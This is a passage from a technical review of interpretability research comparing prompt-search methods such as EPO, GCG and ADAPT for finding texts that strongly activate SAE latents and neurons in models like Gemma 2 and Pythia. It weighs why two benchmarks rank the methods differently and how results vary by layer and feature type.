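EPO also restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best for that value, and discards the rest. The results get worse at first, but within ten rounds they are usually better than before at every level of fluency.

The user ends up with a series of prompts ranging from fluent ones with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations. Comparing the two ends can help show what activates the feature. For one neuron in layer 17, a fairly fluent prompt was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.03 and a cross-entropy of about 4.5. A much stranger one, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", reached 3.62 with a cross-entropy of about 9. The two prompts share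 almost no words, but both mention television or American channels.

One run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor and put roughly 0.9 million tokens through the model (300 rounds of 256 prompts with 12 tokens each), not counting the gradient computation. That is almost a third of the 3.1 million tokens that Neuronpedia used for a feature page, but a single corpus run covers every latent in the layer. Search therefore takes less compute only when someone wants to examine a few features, or a direction for which no one has saved examples.

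### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts and compared the results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example. These are some of the prompts that EPO found:

| Kind of phrase | Relevant part of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
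|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| Spanish | "ejemplo" | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| Misspelt | "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Misspelt | "For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Stacked | "ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Stacked | "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| Stacked | "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Strongest prompt found | "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The top corpus examples alone would probably have shown that the neuron responds to "for example" and "i.e.". The misspellings also show that its response does not depend on exact spelling. It responded strongly to "exmaple", which Thompson and colleagues say one would have to scan a large corpus to find.

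Hardly anyone writes stacked phrases such as "example f.ie.", so a corpus is unlikely to contain them. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, and that its activation rises when more than one is present. The table alone does not prove this, because the prompts also differ in their other words. An ordinary "so for example" reached 7.34 in one prompt and 10.13 in another, a larger gap than the one between most of the stacked phrases and the ordinary ones. A cleaner test would keep the other words fixed and add one phrase at a time.

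The built prompts also produced higher activations than the corpus examples of similar fluency, by 1 to 1.5 at a cross-entropy of about 4.

But the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across the 60 runs. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. This variation affects interpretation as well as the score, because the neuron is polysemantic. Many unrelated prompts activate it up to about 5, while the prompts that activate it more strongly are nearly all about examples. A researcher whose single run ended at 2.4 might have missed this pattern.

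Prompts with higher activations can also be hard to interpret. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the search found prompts with activations above the corpus maximum of 4.6, but the strongest prompts had little in common. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", while others had numbered lists or the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

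Search also does not always beat a corpus when the text has to be normal. The researchers also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens for 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when they accepted any prompt, but the corpus passages were slightly better when they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

### Proposals from other models

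EPO gets stuck partly because it changes one token at a time. Suppose replacing one two-token word with another would improve the prompt. Changing only one token leaves half of each word, which makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects the change and never tries replacing the other token.

Some later versions of EPO can also insert and delete tokens. *ContextBench* introduces two versions that make larger changes using another model's suggestions.

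In EPO-Assist, that model is GPT-4o. Every 50 rounds it receives the current prompts and writes variations on them, which join the search. GPT-4o gets no description of the feature, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts. When it infers correctly, it can turn fragments into a sentence that EPO would have needed many lucky swaps to reach. Suggestions based on a wrong guess usually have low activations, so the search soon drops them.

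EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the procedure keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations. It also keeps each remaining token with 25% probability, to preserve some of the grammar. LLaDA then rewrites the rest, which is a little over half of the prompt on average.

This approach has a weakness for features that depend on context. A feature may fire on one token because of an earlier word on which it doesn't fire. The procedure protects the token but may rewrite the earlier word. The activation then falls, and the new version will probably be rejected in favour of the existing prompts, which wastes a suggestion.

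One latent seemed, from its top corpus examples, to respond to recent celebrities. The EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past, so the corpus examples had made the feature look narrower than it is. Both extensions add little to the running time, because the search calls the other model only occasionally.

### How reliable is the gradient?

All these versions of EPO use GCG's gradient estimate to choose most of their replacements. Cardoso and colleagues tested how good that estimate is on 50 latents from Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they went back through the prompts from the best and worst of six GCG runs. For each prompt, they tried 64 replacements from the 1,024 with the best gradient estimates and another 64 to which the model assigned high probability, and checked which ones raised the activation.

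Among the 1,024 tokens, those with better estimates were hardly more likely to raise the activation. Their improvements were larger on average, because a few of the tokens with the best estimates raised it a great deal.

Among the replacements to which the model assigned a high probability, many that raised the activation had middling gradient estimates, and a surprising number had some of the worst. The tokens with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting.

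The gradient is still useful. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the ones that helped tended to have better gradient estimates. A shortlist of 1,024 tokens is the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. The results would make sense together if the gradient can roughly separate promising tokens from poor ones but can't reliably rank the promising ones.

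In a second experiment, Cardoso and colleagues tested how much the starting prompt matters. They took 50 latents from the last three layers, most of them difficult for GCG, and ran GCG on each latent three times from a prompt the model had written and three times from a string of random tokens.

Runs from the same starting prompt often reached very different activations. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs was 20% of the corpus maximum. For a latent with a corpus maximum of 50, that is a difference of 10 due only to random choices during the search.

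The prompt written by the model gave the better result in 62% of the comparisons. This probably overstates the usual effect of the starting point, because the researchers chose the two prompts as the best and worst of six in an earlier test. The experiment also used only one prompt of each kind, so it can't show that text written by a model is generally a better start than random tokens.

### ADAPT

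Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address these problems. It combines beam search with GCG because, they reasoned, beam search is good at finding a promising starting text and GCG is good at refining it.

The first stage is a beam search that begins with many single tokens and extends them with likely next tokens, as in BEAST. It also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt to improve the words before the one on which the latent fires. Three separate beams run side by side, and each passes its best prompts to the next stage.

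In each of 25 rounds, the program changes the prompts with either a GCG swap, which uses the gradient, or a "logit swap", chosen with equal probability. The logit swap draws a replacement from the model's own predictions, so it can find tokens that work better than the gradient suggests.

ADAPT keeps prompts from different beams in separate groups, because otherwise slight variations of one successful prompt would soon take every place. It keeps ten prompts and guarantees each of the three groups two places. The other four places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its share. A user therefore gets several independent prompts for the same latent. If they all show the same pattern, they are better evidence for it than ten versions of one sentence.

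**Delayed fluency penalty.** The weight on fluency starts near zero and rises during the search:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\mathrm{mid}})}}$$

Here $t$ is the round, $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and $s$ sets how suddenly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum weight of 3, so the weight is 1.5 at the midpoint. Users can also set a threshold, so that the penalty applies only to the part of the cross-entropy above it. The delay lets the early search pass through unreadable prompts. In a separate test with GCG, a strong penalty throughout the search led to lower activations.

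ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on most of the latents tested, though comparing such methods fairly is difficult. A run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor in good conditions, so covering all 16,384 latents of one SAE would take about 15 days. ADAPT is therefore also a tool for examining features individually.

### Prompts for two latents

The search can target any number computable from the model's activations. Cardoso and colleagues, for example, searched for prompts that activate two latents on the same token.

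Simply adding the two activations does not work well, because the search can raise one and ignore the other. They used a score that rewards balance:

$$L(t) = \big(f_i(t)^{0.1} + f_j(t)^{0.1}\big)^{10}$$

The activation pairs 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 10 and 0 all add up to 10. Under this formula, the first pair scores 5,120, the second about 3,260 and the third 10.

ADAPT was tested on pairs of latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. For a latent about Marvel films and one about magnets, it found a prompt that contains "Stark magnet first unveiled". The first two words cover both topics, because Tony Stark is a Marvel character. For the Marvel latent and one that fires on words such as "bit" and "little", the prompt ended with "Avengers is bits". For the magnet latent and one that fires on "syn", the prompt included "magnetism" near the start and "syn" at the end.

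The Marvel and magnet latents both respond to broad contexts. In each of the other two pairs, one latent responds to a broad context and the other to a particular word. The context can come earlier in the prompt, which leaves the last token free for the word. If two latents each need a different word on the same token, there may be no prompt that activates both. But a failed search doesn't prove this, because it may have ended in a local minimum.

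## Which search method gives the best texts, and why do benchmarks disagree?

Two benchmarks of search methods on latents from Gemma 2 2B rank the two best-known methods, EPO and GCG, in opposite orders. GCG maximises activation alone, while EPO also rewards fluent text. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measured different things and gave the methods different resources.

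### Activation ratio and activation rank

One latent may peak at 8 and another at 200, so raw activations cannot be averaged across latents. Both benchmarks therefore use the activation ratio, which is the optimised prompt's activation divided by that of the best corpus example. If the best corpus example reaches 50 and the prompt reaches 60, the ratio is 1.2.

Cardoso and colleagues also report an activation rank, which is the prompt's place among the 15 strongest corpus examples, excluding duplicates. Rank 1 means the prompt has a higher activation than all 15, and rank 16 means it has a lower activation than all of them. The rank depends on how close the top examples' activations are to each other. A prompt with a ratio of 0.9 ranks second if the second-best passage reaches only half the maximum, but 16th if all 15 passages are within 5% of the maximum.

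Both measures depend on the size of the corpus, because adding texts can raise the corpus maximum but never lower it. Here is an invented prompt with an activation of 60, compared with three corpora:

| Corpus size | Best example | 15th-best example | Ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 50 | 38 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 100 million tokens | 64 | 55 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 500 million tokens | 75 | 63 | 0.80 | 16 |

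The corpora used in real studies differ in size by a factor of about 100. For the SAE in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia takes its top examples from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts for the "example" neuron with the best found in 500 million tokens. A ratio above 1 is much easier to reach against the smaller corpus.

The size of the corpus doesn't affect which of two methods wins on a given latent, because both activations are divided by the same number. Win percentages are therefore a safer way to compare methods than average ratios.

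### Cross-entropy as a measure of fluency

Both papers measure fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −ln $p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability a language model gave to each token. A cross-entropy of $c$ means that the model was about as uncertain as it would be with $e^c$ equally likely tokens to choose from. That is about 20 tokens for a cross-entropy of 3, 400 for 6 and 8,100 for 9. Giving every token in Gemma 2's vocabulary the same probability would result in a cross-entropy of about 12.5.

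*ContextBench* counts only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range it reports for human writing. The lower limit is meant to exclude texts that repeat one word, which soon become very predictable. The upper limit is generous enough that Thompson and colleagues' strange prompt beginning "UCLA work, The CW incarnative" would just have passed, with a cross-entropy of 8.97 under Pythia-12B.

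The lower limit can also remove good text. GPT-4o wrote 612 texts for the benchmark, and only 261 were within the range. GPT-4o writes fluently, so most of the others were probably too predictable rather than too strange.

To check the measure, five people rated the fluency of 80 texts from another of the benchmark's tasks, in which a method rewrites one sentence of a short story. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy (texts with lower cross-entropy tended to be rated higher). But the texts, which ranged from GPT-4o's sentences to EPO's, differed enough in fluency to be easy to rank, so the correlation might be weaker among texts of similar quality. *ContextBench* also notes that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repetition, and depends on the language model that measures it.

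### ContextBench

The benchmark has 205 hand-picked latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The detailed results cover the 102 from Gemma, and the headline percentages match those results. The researchers ran each search three times per latent, starting from different snippets of web text. Each run edited 36-token prompts for 150 rounds to maximise the latent's highest activation on any token. EPO kept eight prompts per run and GCG kept one.

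For the win percentages, they compared each method's strongest text within the permitted cross-entropy range:

| Method | Latents with a permitted text | Mean ratio of permitted texts | Latents on which it beat EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 57.0% |
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 6.3% |
| Top corpus examples | 99 | 0.85 | 4.1% |
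| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 2.7% |

The two extended versions have a small advantage over plain EPO. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's win percentage runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the one for EPO-Assist includes 50%.

GPT-4o did badly even though it received each latent's top corpus examples and Neuronpedia's description of it. Sometimes this information misled it. For example, one latent fires mostly on the number "1", but GPT-4o followed a description that suggested something else. The EPO methods worked without the description and found texts that activated the latent strongly.

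The mean ratios need caution. No corpus example should have a ratio above 1, because the divisor is the highest activation in the corpus, but theirs range from −1.77 to 35.38. The stored maximum and the new measurements must therefore differ in some way for at least some latents. The negative values suggest that the researchers measured activations before the step that sets weak ones to zero. A single ratio of 35 can also noticeably raise the mean.

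GCG had no permitted text for 22 of the 102 latents. The percentages fit 79 latents exactly, with 73 wins for EPO, five for GCG and one tie, so the researchers seem to have left these 22 out instead of counting them as losses for GCG.

### The comparison with ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues compared their own method, ADAPT, with GCG, EPO and the beam search BEAST. They tested the methods on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25, sampled to cover low, medium and high values of density, diversity and locality. They did not include fluency in their scores.

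For each pair of methods, this table shows which one reached the higher activation on more latents:

| Better method | Compared with | Share of latents on which it was better |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT was clearly the best of the four methods. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if it ranked near the top of the 15 corpus examples, and by that measure there were hardly any latents on which GCG succeeded and ADAPT failed.

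However, the methods did different amounts of searching. GCG ran for 50 rounds and ADAPT for 25, but ADAPT's rounds came after a beam search that started from 5,000 sequences. BEAST tested about 41,000 candidates. GCG tested 9,600 if it tried 32 variants of each of its six prompts in every round. Some of ADAPT's lead over GCG may come from the extra search rather than its design.

### Why the two rankings differ

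The benchmarks differ in nearly every setting that could affect the comparison between GCG and EPO:

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Cross-entropy must be 3 to 9 | Ignored |
| Separate attempts per latent | GCG 3, EPO 3 | GCG 6, EPO 1 |
| Prompts kept in each attempt | GCG 1, EPO 8 | GCG 1, EPO 6 |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Length in tokens | 36 | GCG 10, EPO 8 to 15 |
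| Where the activation counts | Any token | Last token |
| Gemma layers | 15 and above | 3 to 25 |
| Winner | EPO, on 92.4% | GCG, on 63.2% |

**The fluency filter** is the most obvious explanation, because nothing in GCG keeps its texts within the permitted range. In *ContextBench*, 182 of GCG's 306 texts fell outside that range, compared with 84 of EPO's 838. If GCG's strongest text for a latent was unreadable, a weaker one took its place in the comparison.

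A filter like this can reverse a ranking. In the story task, where the goal was to make a chosen word more likely to come next, *ContextBench* tested EPO-Assist with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had the larger average effect (2.18 against 1.71). But GPT-4o-mini's texts were more fluent, so more of them passed the filter, and among the texts that passed, GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the time.

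For latents, though, the filter is probably not the main reason for EPO's lead. Without it, EPO's mean ratio was 3.33 and GCG's was 2.18, even though EPO's average includes prompts that it kept for their fluency rather than their activation. These averages have the divisor problem described above, and they cover all texts instead of the best one for each latent. But they don't suggest that GCG was ahead before the filter removed its best texts.

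Cardoso and colleagues explain EPO's poor result mainly by the way it selects prompts. Their version of GCG improves six prompts independently and returns the best. EPO's six prompts compete with each other and soon all become slight variations of one text, so EPO in effect makes only one attempt to GCG's six.

If a single attempt finds the right pattern for a latent 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of six attempts finds it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. GCG's extra attempts alone could therefore give it a large lead, even if a single EPO attempt were somewhat better than a single GCG attempt. This explanation is plausible because both methods are known to give very different results from one run to the next. But Cardoso and colleagues did not test it, for example by running EPO six times or GCG once.

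In *ContextBench* both methods had three attempts, so GCG had no such advantage. This would explain why GCG did not win there, but not why it lost so badly.

The number of candidates may be part of the answer. EPO kept eight prompts in each run, while GCG kept one. If both methods tested the same number of variants of each prompt, EPO tested eight times as many in total. It also had more final texts that could pass the filter, about eight per latent compared with GCG's three.

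Another result in *ContextBench* fits this explanation. When the target was the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, with the same fluency filter. The results for this experiment include 2,391 GCG texts, or about 23 per latent, so GCG apparently had many more attempts as well. We can't tell from the data whether the new target or the extra attempts reversed the order.

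In the original experiments of Thompson and colleagues, EPO ran for 300 rounds with eight prompts and tested 76,800 candidates. In the comparison with ADAPT, it would have tested only 9,600, with 50 rounds and six prompts. A longer run would probably have helped, but perhaps more with fluency than with activation. When Thompson and colleagues plotted the progress of one run, much of the later improvement was among the more fluent prompts, which would barely raise its score in a benchmark that ignores fluency.

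**The scale of the activations.** Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for targets of about the same size as the cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling. Suppose the weight on fluency is 1 and a change makes a prompt more fluent by 2 points. EPO would accept the change if it lowered an activation of 8 by less than a quarter, or an activation of 200 by less than 1%. *ContextBench* avoids this problem by dividing each latent's activation by its corpus maximum during the search. Cardoso and colleagues used weights from 0.1 to 15 for latents whose maxima vary greatly between layers. For latents with small activations, most of EPO's prompts may have been optimised mainly for fluency. Neither study tested this.

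Cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, so one strange token matters less in a longer text. If every token in a text has a cross-entropy of 4, replacing one with a token at 15 that activates the latent raises the average to 4.3 in a 36-token text and to 5.1 in a ten-token text. The longer texts in *ContextBench* therefore make it easier for EPO to include an unusual trigger, but this smaller penalty doesn't help the other method. Longer texts also give both methods more tokens on which the latent could fire, while in the other benchmark the trigger had to work on the last token.

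GCG did better in early layers than in late ones, and *ContextBench* tests no early layers. Its researchers also chose latents they found interesting and excluded those that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. These choices may have helped EPO, but they can't explain the reversal alone, because EPO also underperformed in the late layers in Cardoso and colleagues' results.

The filter is the only explanation for the disagreement that we can check almost directly, using the unfiltered averages. We infer the other explanations from differences in design, and several of them probably contributed.

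### A comparison with equal budgets

In November 2026, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* compared GCG and EPO on 64 directions, using 32-token texts and nearly the same number of candidates for each method. GCG improved one text for 150 steps and tested 512 candidates at each step, 76,800 in all. EPO improved three texts for 300 steps and tested 85 candidates per text at each step, 76,500 in all. The researchers scored how well each final text matched its direction.

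| | GCG | EPO |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per direction | 76,800 | 76,500 |
| Lead on the raw score | 0.034 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.067) | |
| Lead on the centred score | | 0.006 (−0.033 to 0.045) |
| Mean cross-entropy | 13.22 | 4.91 |
| Relative cost | 1 | 3.4 |

GCG scored slightly higher than EPO on the raw score, but there was no clear difference on a centred version, which subtracts an average. GCG's texts were as improbable as strings of random tokens, while EPO's were close to ordinary language. For the same number of candidates, EPO took 3.4 times as much computing time, mostly because it needs an extra pass through the model to calculate fluency exactly.

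With similar budgets, EPO produced much more fluent text and lost little or no strength. This makes it more likely that the large margins in the two benchmarks came from differences in how many attempts and candidates each method had. The result may not carry over fully to SAE latents, because the score measures only a match with a direction, but a latent also has a threshold below which it is off.

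The same experiment suggests that neither GCG nor EPO is close to the limit. MAEM, the method the paper introduces, scored about 0.42 higher than either when it kept the best of eight texts. That is more than ten times the gap between those two on the raw score.

ADAPT has the best evidence for reaching high activations with short prompts, and EPO-Inpainting has the best evidence for reaching them with fairly fluent text. Neither benchmark shows which of the two is better, because *ContextBench* does not include ADAPT and Cardoso and colleagues did not test EPO-Inpainting. Anyone who uses GCG or EPO should run it several times on the same latent, whichever benchmark they trust more.

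### Does fluency help people understand a feature?

Cardoso and colleagues tested two ways a preference for fluent text could help. It could guide the search away from poor local minima, which would raise activations, or it could make the resulting prompts easier to interpret, even if their activations are no higher.

To test how a fluency penalty affects the search, they ran GCG with a constant penalty of weight 0.3, 1, 3 or 9 on 50 latents from the last three layers, most of them difficult. Higher weights led to lower activation ratios across the whole set, so a constant penalty made the search worse. The experiment doesn't cover ADAPT's own penalty, which stays weak until late in the search.

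For the effect on understanding, three raters judged prompts for 60 latents. These were the same 50 latents and ten more for which the search had beaten the best corpus example. For each latent the raters saw one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of weight 1 and one from ADAPT, in random order. They rated each prompt from 1 to 5:

1. The prompt has no discernible pattern.
2. It is in the right general area of meaning, but otherwise uninterpretable.
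3. The pattern is understandable with the context provided, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clear but differs from the corpus examples, for instance because it is in another language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

GCG with the penalty received about the same ratings as GCG without it. Activation mattered more, and for plain GCG its correlation with rating was 0.645, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Nearly all prompts with higher activations than the best corpus example were interpretable, even though the search did not favour readable text. The relationship was less clear among weaker prompts. The ten extra latents may have strengthened the correlation, because they were chosen for their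 high activations.

ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than those of the other two methods. This could be due to the prompts' higher activations, ADAPT's late fluency penalty, or both.

The study doesn't support the idea that fluency makes prompts easier to understand, but it is a weak test of that idea. A penalty of weight 1 may have changed the prompts very little. The difficult latents came from the last three layers, where activations tend to be highest. For a latent with an activation of 100, lowering the cross-entropy by 5 improves the objective only as much as a 5% increase in activation, so fluency would usually have little effect on the search. A better test would compare prompts with similar activations and very different cross-entropies, such as those at the two ends of an EPO run.

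The raters also knew what to look for. They had the strongest corpus examples, the researchers' explanation of the latent, and the model's three most likely next tokens for each prompt. They could also look the latent up on Neuronpedia. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnetism" in a string of fragments that would be meaningless to anyone else. One of the three raters was also an author of the study, and might have recognised the style of ADAPT's prompts despite the random order.

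The study therefore measured whether people could recognise a known pattern in a prompt, not whether the prompt could help them discover an unknown one. A prompt that reveals more can even score lower on its scale. If the raters had judged Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron, a prompt that repeated "for example" could have received a 5, while a more revealing one with the Spanish "ejemplo" would have received a 4. To test discovery, researchers would have to show people only the prompts, ask what the latent responds to, and check the answers against new texts.

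## Does the answer change with the layer and the kind of feature?

A search method that does well in one layer may do badly in another. In tests by Cardoso and colleagues, GCG beat BEAST overall, but it led only in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. The kind of feature also matters, because a latent that fires on one particular word requires a different search from one that fires on any joyful passage.

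### Search results by layer

Cardoso and colleagues compared the methods' mean activation ratios in layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents, and in the early layers GCG often succeeded where BEAST did not. ADAPT, which combines the two approaches, matched or beat the other methods in all six layers.

They also calculated how hard each latent is for GCG by averaging the activation ratio over all rounds and all six prompts, then taking the inverse. If every prompt reaches the corpus maximum immediately and stays there, the hardness is 1. If the average ratio is 0.25, the hardness is 4. The harder latents were in layers 17, 21 and 25.

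The experiments don't show why GCG gets worse with depth. One plausible reason is that early latents often depend on one or two tokens, so a single good swap can activate them. A late latent may depend on a whole passage, or on which word the model predicts next. The model seldom gives any particular next word a high probability after GCG's strings of fragments, whereas BEAST builds its text from the model's own predictions.

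The few neurons that Thompson and colleagues examined in Pythia-12B fit this explanation, since only those in later layers responded much to words before the last few tokens.

The top corpus activations also grow with depth, but the activation ratio corrects for this.

Random directions show a different pattern. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on them in Pythia-12B, they measured success by

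$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is the best alignment that EPO reached, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over 1,024 random prompts. If random prompts average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and EPO reaches 6, then $z$ is 8. The scores were substantially lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

EPO may have searched less well in the middle layers, but $z$ also falls if random prompts vary more there. Random directions also differ from latents, which training has selected as useful for describing the model's activations. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither shows in general which layers are hardest to search.

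### How the mix of layers can reverse a ranking

Suppose GCG beats beam search on 70% of latents in early layers, 55% in middle layers and 35% in late layers. Two invented benchmarks test the same two methods on 300 latents each:

| | Early latents | Middle latents | Late latents | GCG's wins | GCG's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 + 55 + 35 = 160 | 53% |
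| Benchmark B | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 + 55 + 70 = 125 | 42% |

GCG wins in benchmark A and loses in benchmark B, even though each method's performance in any given layer is the same in both. Someone studying an early layer would choose the wrong method if they relied on benchmark B, as would someone studying a late layer who relied on benchmark A.

Results for the layer in question are a better guide, but they come from fewer latents. Cardoso and colleagues tested 81 per layer, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A narrow lead in one layer, such as BEAST's in the last layers, is therefore weak evidence.

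### What activating texts show at different depths

Top-activating examples are also easier to interpret in some layers than in others. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they took the tokens on which it peaks and calculated the share that were also among the 20 tokens its direction favours under the logit lens. They call this share the input score.

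Latents in the first half of the model tend to have high input scores. One in layer 8 that fires on "primary" scores 0.82. In the last third, typical scores fall to nearly zero, and the latents instead tend to promote the words that come next. One in layer 22 promotes forms of the word "hair" but has an input score of 0, so it fires most strongly on other tokens. Its top examples might highlight "her" in one passage and "curly" in another, and look meaningless to a reader who doesn't check which word is likely to follow. Cardoso and colleagues therefore showed their raters the model's most likely next tokens with each prompt.

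Latents in the middle layers score low on this measure, and they don't strongly promote particular words either.

A low input score doesn't mean that the activating texts have no pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent describe what activates each of 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers. A language model then wrote texts that fitted the description and near misses that did not. The agent could revise its description for up to ten rounds. The table shows how often the latents behaved as the first and final descriptions predicted:

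| Layer | Fitting texts that activated the latent (first → final) | Near misses that did not (first → final) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% → 96% | 94% → 96% |
| 6 | 84% → 95% | 79% → 92% |
| 12 | 84% → 95% | 80% → 90% |
| 18 | 86% → 90% | 75% → 91% |
| 24 | 86% → 94% | 74% → 94% |

The first descriptions were most accurate in layer 0, where many latents respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. In layer 24, about a quarter of the near misses activated the latent, so the first descriptions often didn't specify the limits of the pattern. Revising the descriptions removed most of the difference between layers. The final figures are somewhat too high, because the agent used the same kind of test to choose which version to keep.

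### Latents that respond to one word or to many

*ContextBench* compares results across latents that differ in vocabulary diversity, locality and density. Diversity had the largest effect. All versions of EPO reached higher activation ratios on more diverse latents, with the steepest increases for EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist. GCG improved less, while GPT-4o's texts and the corpus examples had low ratios throughout.

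Locality and density had smaller effects. Ratios were higher for latents that fire on longer stretches than for those that fire on single tokens, but differed less between latents that fire on longer stretches and those that respond to whole passages. Ratios were highest for latents of medium density.

A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean the search was easier. A corpus contains thousands of question marks, so for a latent that detects them, a built prompt may have little room to improve on the best corpus example. For a latent that responds to joyful moods, a prompt can contain more joyful words than any natural passage would.

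More local latents also tend to have lower diversity. Among the 102 Gemma latents in the detailed results, 28 of the 47 most local have low diversity, compared with 6 of the 24 least local. Comparing local latents with the rest therefore partly compares less diverse latents with more diverse ones.

Looking at each combination of the three axes separately would avoid this, but 18 of the 27 combinations contain only two or three latents, so the winner in each of those is weak evidence about the methods. In one combination with two latents, the corpus examples have the best mean ratio, at 11.18, even though a corpus example should never exceed 1.

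### Single words and required contexts

Cardoso and colleagues compare searching for a prompt that activates a single-token latent to looking for a needle in a haystack. Until the prompt contains that token, the latent's activation may provide no signal to guide the search.

GCG needs the gradient much more for a latent that responds to a single token than for one that responds to many. In the tests, GCG tried 32 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or 1,600 for each starting prompt. If the right token is always among the 512 that the gradient shortlists, GCG has about a 96% chance of trying it at least once. If GCG instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary of about 256,000, the chance would be 0.6%. But if the latent responds to any of 500 tokens, random draws would find at least one of them 96% of the time.

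Trying every token is a simpler solution for single-token latents. Liu and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on each of 255,994 tokens separately, with only the start-of-text marker before it. This meant processing about 0.5 million tokens, roughly a ninth as many as in Neuronpedia's corpus run for this model, and the results of one scan can be used for every latent.

The single-token scan fails when a latent fires only in certain contexts. One latent in layer 18 did not fire on any of the single tokens. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the latent, including "soundness" (9.75) and "flawless" (9.06). A beam search that starts from single tokens could not rank "Despite" above any other word unless it could measure how close an inactive latent is to firing. The agent requested further scans for 5 of the 100 latents in this experiment, all of them in layer 18.

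### Very common latents

Some SAE latents are active on more than 10% of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these are just a by-product of training. They removed the directions of such latents from the activations of layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer of these frequently active latents, which suggests that the original ones captured something in the model.

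These latents represent different things at different layers. Before layer 10, many track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. In the final layer, some promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One of these, active on 15% of tokens, promotes tokens that begin with M.

In the middle layers, some features seem to stand for different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one was active on facts about casinos and the other on a search for a buyer. In another, the pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

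To test this, the researchers amplified one latent of a pair while the model continued a text. They then had a judge model classify which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Both a list of top examples from many documents and a single optimised prompt would therefore be misleading for these latents.

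Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the very common latents they found.

### Stratified sampling

A random sample may contain hardly any latents of an uncommon kind. If 2% of the latents in a layer are common, diverse and not local, a random sample of 81 would include one or two of them. Cardoso and colleagues used stratified sampling to cover every kind:

1. Calculate the density, diversity and locality of the first 1,000 latents in the layer's SAE.
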